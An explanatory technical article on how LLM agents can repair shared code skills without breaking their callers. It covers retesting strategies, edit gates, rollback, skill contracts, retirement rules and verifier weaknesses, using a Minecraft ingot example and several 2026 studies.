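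Another option is to store the corrected skill under a new name and leave the existing callers *pinned* to the old version, meaning they keep using exactly that version. The callers keep working, and the agent can move them to the new skill one at a time. But the library now holds two skills with nearly identical descriptions, so a search for a new task may return the faulty one.

The agent could also leave the loop unchanged and edit the description to say that the skill takes one ingot fewer than requested. This takes little work, but every future caller has to allow for the missing ingot. It also works only when the error is constant. Callers can't correct for `gatherFuel` with a fixed adjustment, because it collects cobblestone on some runs and coal on others.

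### Code that the repair doesn't reach

A program that copied the loop from `takeIngots` doesn't call the skill, so repairing the skill doesn't change the program's code. The program keeps working if it also copied the practice of requesting an extra ingot. Otherwise it stays broken, and the agent may wrongly believe it has fixed the problem everywhere.

Searching the library for the faulty line will find exact copies, but not copies that an agent has since edited or skills that describe the same procedure in prose. Leaving the search to a model isn't reliable either. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) tested agents on a similar job, updating written skills for software projects after a new release. Even leading agents struggled to do this reliably when given the official code changes.

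### Choosing what to retest

The obvious test after a repair is to rerun whatever failed, but this doesn't check other uses of the skill. *Validation-Gated ML Pipeline Synthesis with Expert-Grounded Self-Evolving Skills* (2026) describes a system that reruns only the affected step, on the exact input that caused trouble, and accepts the revision if the step passes without a retry. A pass is good evidence that the revision fixes the known problem, but the new `takeIngots` would pass a test like this despite the damage to all three callers.

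The retest should also cover the repaired skill's original job. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) found that some repairs improved a model's accuracy when it combined skills but largely erased the edited skill. These skills were trained into the model's weights, where changes interfere with each other more easily than in code, so the result is only a warning for code libraries. Testing skills one at a time can also miss interference between them. In the same study, 70 of 72 trained skills would have passed a test on their own, yet every ordered pair interfered when the model had to apply both in one call.

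The agent can then find the repaired skill's dependents by following the arrows in the skill graph backward, which gives every skill that could run the changed code. Old call traces give a shorter list of tasks that did run it, with realistic inputs, but they leave out any caller that hasn't yet met the relevant conditions. It makes sense to start with the direct callers, because a change has to pass through them to reach anything higher up.

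The conditions of the test can matter more than the number of runs. Suppose `craftBucket` fails only when the chest holds exactly three ingots, which happens on 10% of runs. The agent would need 29 ordinary runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure, but only one run if it first puts exactly three ingots in the chest.

### Keeping an edit only if it fixes more than it breaks

GraphSkillAA, which stores written rules in a graph, has the most explicit procedure for choosing what to retest. Shang and colleagues call its two stages the Local Gate and the Big Gate.

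Before any editing starts, the system sorts its practice questions into groups of four similar ones. For each proposed edit, the Local Gate reruns the groups that contain the failures behind the edit and the groups in which the student model reported using the edited rule. It also reruns any group with a missing or invalid usage record, since the rule might have played a part there. The edit stays only if

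fixed > broken + unresolved

where "fixed" counts wrong answers that are now right, "broken" counts right answers that are now wrong, and "unresolved" counts the original failures that remain. Suppose four failures prompted an edit, which fixes three of them and breaks one other answer. Then 3 > 1 + 1, and the edit stays. If it breaks two answers, the system rejects it. A rejected edit may get one revision and a second test before the system restores the old text.

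This rule could keep the fault in `takeIngots` in place. Suppose a new shears-making skill requests two ingots, gets one and fails. Correcting the loop fixes that failure but breaks `craftBucket` and `payPartner`. If the retest detects both problems, the repair is rejected unless the agent changes the callers in the same edit. GraphSkillAA allows for this by grouping related edits, such as a new rule and the link that connects it to an old one, and keeping or reverting each group as a whole.

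The Big Gate then merges all the surviving edits and reruns every practice question. If the merged version doesn't correct more answers than it breaks, the system restores the graph from the start of the round. This second check is necessary because the student reads the whole graph, so an edit can affect questions that never used the edited rule. Shang and colleagues found that 3% to 10% of questions outside the locally retested set regressed.

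Removing the Local Gate lowered final accuracy by an average of 4.9 percentage points across two student models and three types of question. Removing the Big Gate lowered GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy by 1.2 to 4.6 points but made no net difference for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. The Local Gate probably helps because it evaluates each edit separately. A test of only the merged graph can accept a harmful edit along with several good ones, or reject them all.

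GraphSkillAA's rules are linked passages of prose that a model reads together, so the experiments test combinations of rules but not code that calls other code.

### What a three-task window can miss

In Programmatic Skill Networks, Shi and colleagues' Minecraft system, skills can call one another. Each restructuring of the library, such as moving a shared routine into a new skill, is provisional. The system checks the success rate over three recent tasks that involve the affected skills, and if the rate has dropped by more than 20%, it reverses the change using a log of inverse operations.

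With only three tasks, the success rate can be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Any drop therefore exceeds 20%, so one additional failure is enough to reverse the change. If tasks fail 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, a harmless change made after three successes has a 27% chance of being reversed (1 − 0.9³).

The more serious problem is damage that the window misses. If a change makes 9% of runs fail, all three tasks will still pass about 75% of the time. The window can also miss a failure that happens every time but affects only one caller. Suppose 20 skills call the new routine, the change breaks one of them, and the three tasks use three different callers. There is only a 15% chance that the broken one is among them.

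Reversing the change also restores only the library. Any ingots that `payPartner` has already given away stay with the other player.

The rollback check is for restructuring, which is supposed to leave behavior unchanged, and doesn't cover repairs. When the system repairs a skill, it can adapt callers to the change, and it keeps its five most recent repair proposals to prevent contradictory edits. But it doesn't update skills that didn't run in the failed task. If a failed bucket task led the system to correct `takeIngots`, it could adjust `craftBucket` in the same repair, but `payPartner` would go on requesting six ingots. Because a repair changes behavior on purpose, it needs a check on other callers at least as much as restructuring does.

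### Contracts between skills

Some of this trouble can be avoided by giving each skill a contract. In *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026), the contract has five parts: what must be true before the skill runs, the operation itself, what it produces, a validator that checks the product, and its known ways of failing. A maintenance program then merges duplicates in the library, adds missing validators, repairs or retires bad skills, and inserts an *adapter*, a small conversion step, where one skill's output has the wrong type for the next.

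A validator that compared the number of ingots taken with the number requested would catch the fault in `takeIngots`. A type check would miss it, because three ingots and four ingots have the same type. If that validator had been in place from the start, the first caller would have exposed the fault before any workaround existed.

SkillOps also passes risk along the dependency graph. A skill's new risk score is a weighted average of its own score and the highest score among the skills it depends on. Suppose `smeltIron` has a score of 0.1 and depends on `gatherFuel`, which has a score of 0.8. If the two are weighted equally, the new score for `smeltIron` is 0.45. It may then get an extra validator even though its own score was low.

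Song and colleagues tested SkillOps on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with a library of 200 skills. The full system succeeded on 79.5% of tasks, compared with 71.9% without library maintenance and 38.0% without the step that adds validators. Removing the step that passes on risk scores barely changed the success rate, which was 79.0%, because the planner didn't yet use the validators when it chose skills.

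These numbers are limited evidence about faulty code, because the scoring compares the agent's planned sequence of actions with a reference sequence and doesn't test whether validators catch wrong results while skills run. Song and colleagues also added the maintenance program to seven other agents, which gained between 0 and 2.9 percentage points. The experiments cover skills that feed results to one another in a plan, but not functions that call other skills.

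### Retiring skills that do harm

Instead of repairing a bad skill, a system can remove it. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Library Drift*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 a library of written advice for short programming problems and let the library change over 100 rounds. Each skill has a contribution score:

contribution = (successes − failures) / trials

The system retires a skill after at least 100 trials if its score is −0.10 or lower, meaning a success rate of 45% or less. It keeps at most 50 active skills and removes the lowest-scoring one when it needs room.

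On 40 held-out problems, the success rate rose from 0.258 before the library had any active skills to an average of 0.584 over the last ten rounds. When the system kept writing skills but never showed them to the model, the rate barely changed.

Retiring skills too early was worse than having no library. In one variant, the system could retire a skill after only 20 trials, and did so if its score was zero or below. The run ended with two active skills, and the success rate fell slightly along the way. Chance explains much of this. A skill that succeeds 60% of the time has about a 24% chance of ten or fewer successes in its first 20 trials, which is few enough for this rule to retire it. Under the standard rule, the same skill has about a 0.2% chance of qualifying for retirement at its hundredth trial.

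The experiments don't show how much of the overall gain came from retirement, because none of the eight variants switched it off completely. Removing a guide to writing skills reduced the gain the most, from 0.328 to 0.187. The contribution score doesn't compare results with and without a skill, so on problems the model solves 26% of the time, a skill that neither helps nor hurts would score about −0.48 and eventually be retired.

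Zhang and colleagues tested separate pieces of advice, each used in a single model call. In a code library, however, retiring `takeIngots` would leave three callers calling a function that no longer exists. The fault is also unlikely to trigger retirement, because the callers' workarounds give `takeIngots` an excellent record.

In *OpenKAGE* (2026), several agents share code skills, but only a skill's author may revise or retire it. Each morning, the author sees the skill's successes and failures for the current version and, separately, for all versions, so a repaired skill isn't trusted because of its old code's successes. But when an author combines several successful pieces of code into a new skill, the system stores the combination without running it first.

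### Rechecking what the library already holds

*SKILL-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives each written skill a version number and a rubric, which lists when the skill applies and what an observer should see if an agent follows it. After each task, the system compares the rubric result with the task's outcome. A failed run that satisfies the rubric suggests the rubric is too loose, and a successful run that violates it suggests the rubric is too strict. Either mismatch can lead a language model to propose a revision.

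Skill-V tests the revision by scoring stored logs of earlier runs with both the old and the new rubric. It keeps the old version unless the new rubric agrees with the outcomes at least as often, rejects no larger a share of the successful runs, and does at least as well when successes and failures count equally.

With this check, Skill-V accepted 10 revisions, and its agent succeeded on 95.3% of ALFWorld tasks. Without it, the system accepted 46 revisions, 9 of which were worse on at least one measure, and success fell to 75.0%. Part of that gap may come from training, because the researchers trained the agent's model while the library was changing.

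Scoring old logs takes much less compute than running tasks again, but it tests only whether the rubric describes past runs correctly. If a revision also changes the procedure, scoring old logs can't test what an agent would do under the new one. Skill-V's skills are also separate pieces of advice, so the experiment has no callers that a revision could break.

*When Agent Skills Go Stale* (Soatto, 2026) examines skills that went wrong because their environment changed. Some once-useful skills cut task performance by more than 10 percentage points compared with no skill, or raised the cost of a task by nearly 40%. In other cases the agent still succeeded but the skill saved less effort than before, which a pass-or-fail check would not reveal.

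Soatto's remedy replays checks from earlier successful runs, without extra model calls. If the results conflict with the skill's contents, the system repairs the affected part and validates the update, or rebuilds the skill when a small repair isn't enough. Across four task settings and two models, this raised accuracy by up to 67 percentage points and cut steps by up to 37% compared with reusing the outdated skill.

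The experiments involve changes in the environment, not repairs to a shared skill, but the two are similar from a caller's side. If the agent had saved a check that `payPartner` hands over exactly five ingots, replaying that check after the repair would show that the skill now hands over six.

Saved checks on `takeIngots` itself would be misleading. In every past success, the skill took one ingot fewer than requested, so the correct repair would look like a new fault. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) notes more generally that earlier checks may become invalid when an upstream result changes. After a repair, it is therefore safer to check the callers' final results than to compare the skill's output with values recorded before it, unless someone has confirmed that those values were right.

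### What retesting costs

The number of retests grows with the number of callers. For 20 callers, 29 ordinary runs each would be 580 runs, while one well-chosen run each would be 20. But more callers also mean more possible damage. Retesting a particular caller is worthwhile if the expected harm from a broken caller outweighs the effort of the test. That expected harm is the chance that the repair broke the caller multiplied by the harm it would do before anyone noticed. The number of other callers doesn't affect this comparison, so a skill with many callers calls for planning more tests rather than skipping them.

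An agent can save effort by marking rarely used callers as unchecked and testing them only when it next needs them. This is sensible for `craftShield`, where a mistake is harmless, but not for `payPartner`, which gives things away.

The tests can also be shorter. *EVISKILL* (2026) replays only the stretch of a recorded run where an edit could matter and copies the earlier steps from the recording. This reduced the steps from 53,242 to 18,007 in one replay stage and from 3,863 to 1,205 in the other. Copying steps is safe only if the edit could not have changed them.

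*Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) instead makes tests easier to reuse. Its test cases contain placeholders that the system fills with current data when the test runs, so the same case can run again whenever someone changes the skill, the model or a tool. The cases also check the agent's process, such as whether it read back a database before allocating anything.

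### When the same verifier approves the repair

Some systems don't test repairs. According to *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), Hermes Agent edits skills without a test by default. *EvoGuard* (2026), which examined rewrites based on a single run, concludes that adopting every rewrite lets a skill drift.

A test is only as useful as its verifier. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) points out that the acceptance test determines which improvements and which regressions an agent keeps. A verifier that let a fault into the library may well, for the same reason, approve a repair that doesn't work.

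Suppose half of attempted repairs leave the cobblestone fault in `gatherFuel`, where it causes a visible failure on 9% of runs. If one clean run is enough for approval, the verifier approves 91% of the failed repairs, and about 48% of approved repairs still have the fault. Now suppose the agent tests each repair with no coal nearby and none in its inventory. A failed repair then passes only about 10% of the time, and only about 9% of approved repairs still have the fault.

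A simple safeguard is to run the old version on the same test first. If the old version passes too, the test can't show that the repair worked.

To check the callers, the agent can run each one from the same starting state with the old `takeIngots` and with the new one, then compare the resulting states of the world. A loose verifier might accept both payments because the partner received at least five ingots, but the comparison would show that `payPartner` handed over five before the repair and six after it. The agent would then have to explain the difference before keeping the edit. The comparison requires restoring the starting state, which is easy with files or a saved game but often impossible once an agent has acted in the outside world.
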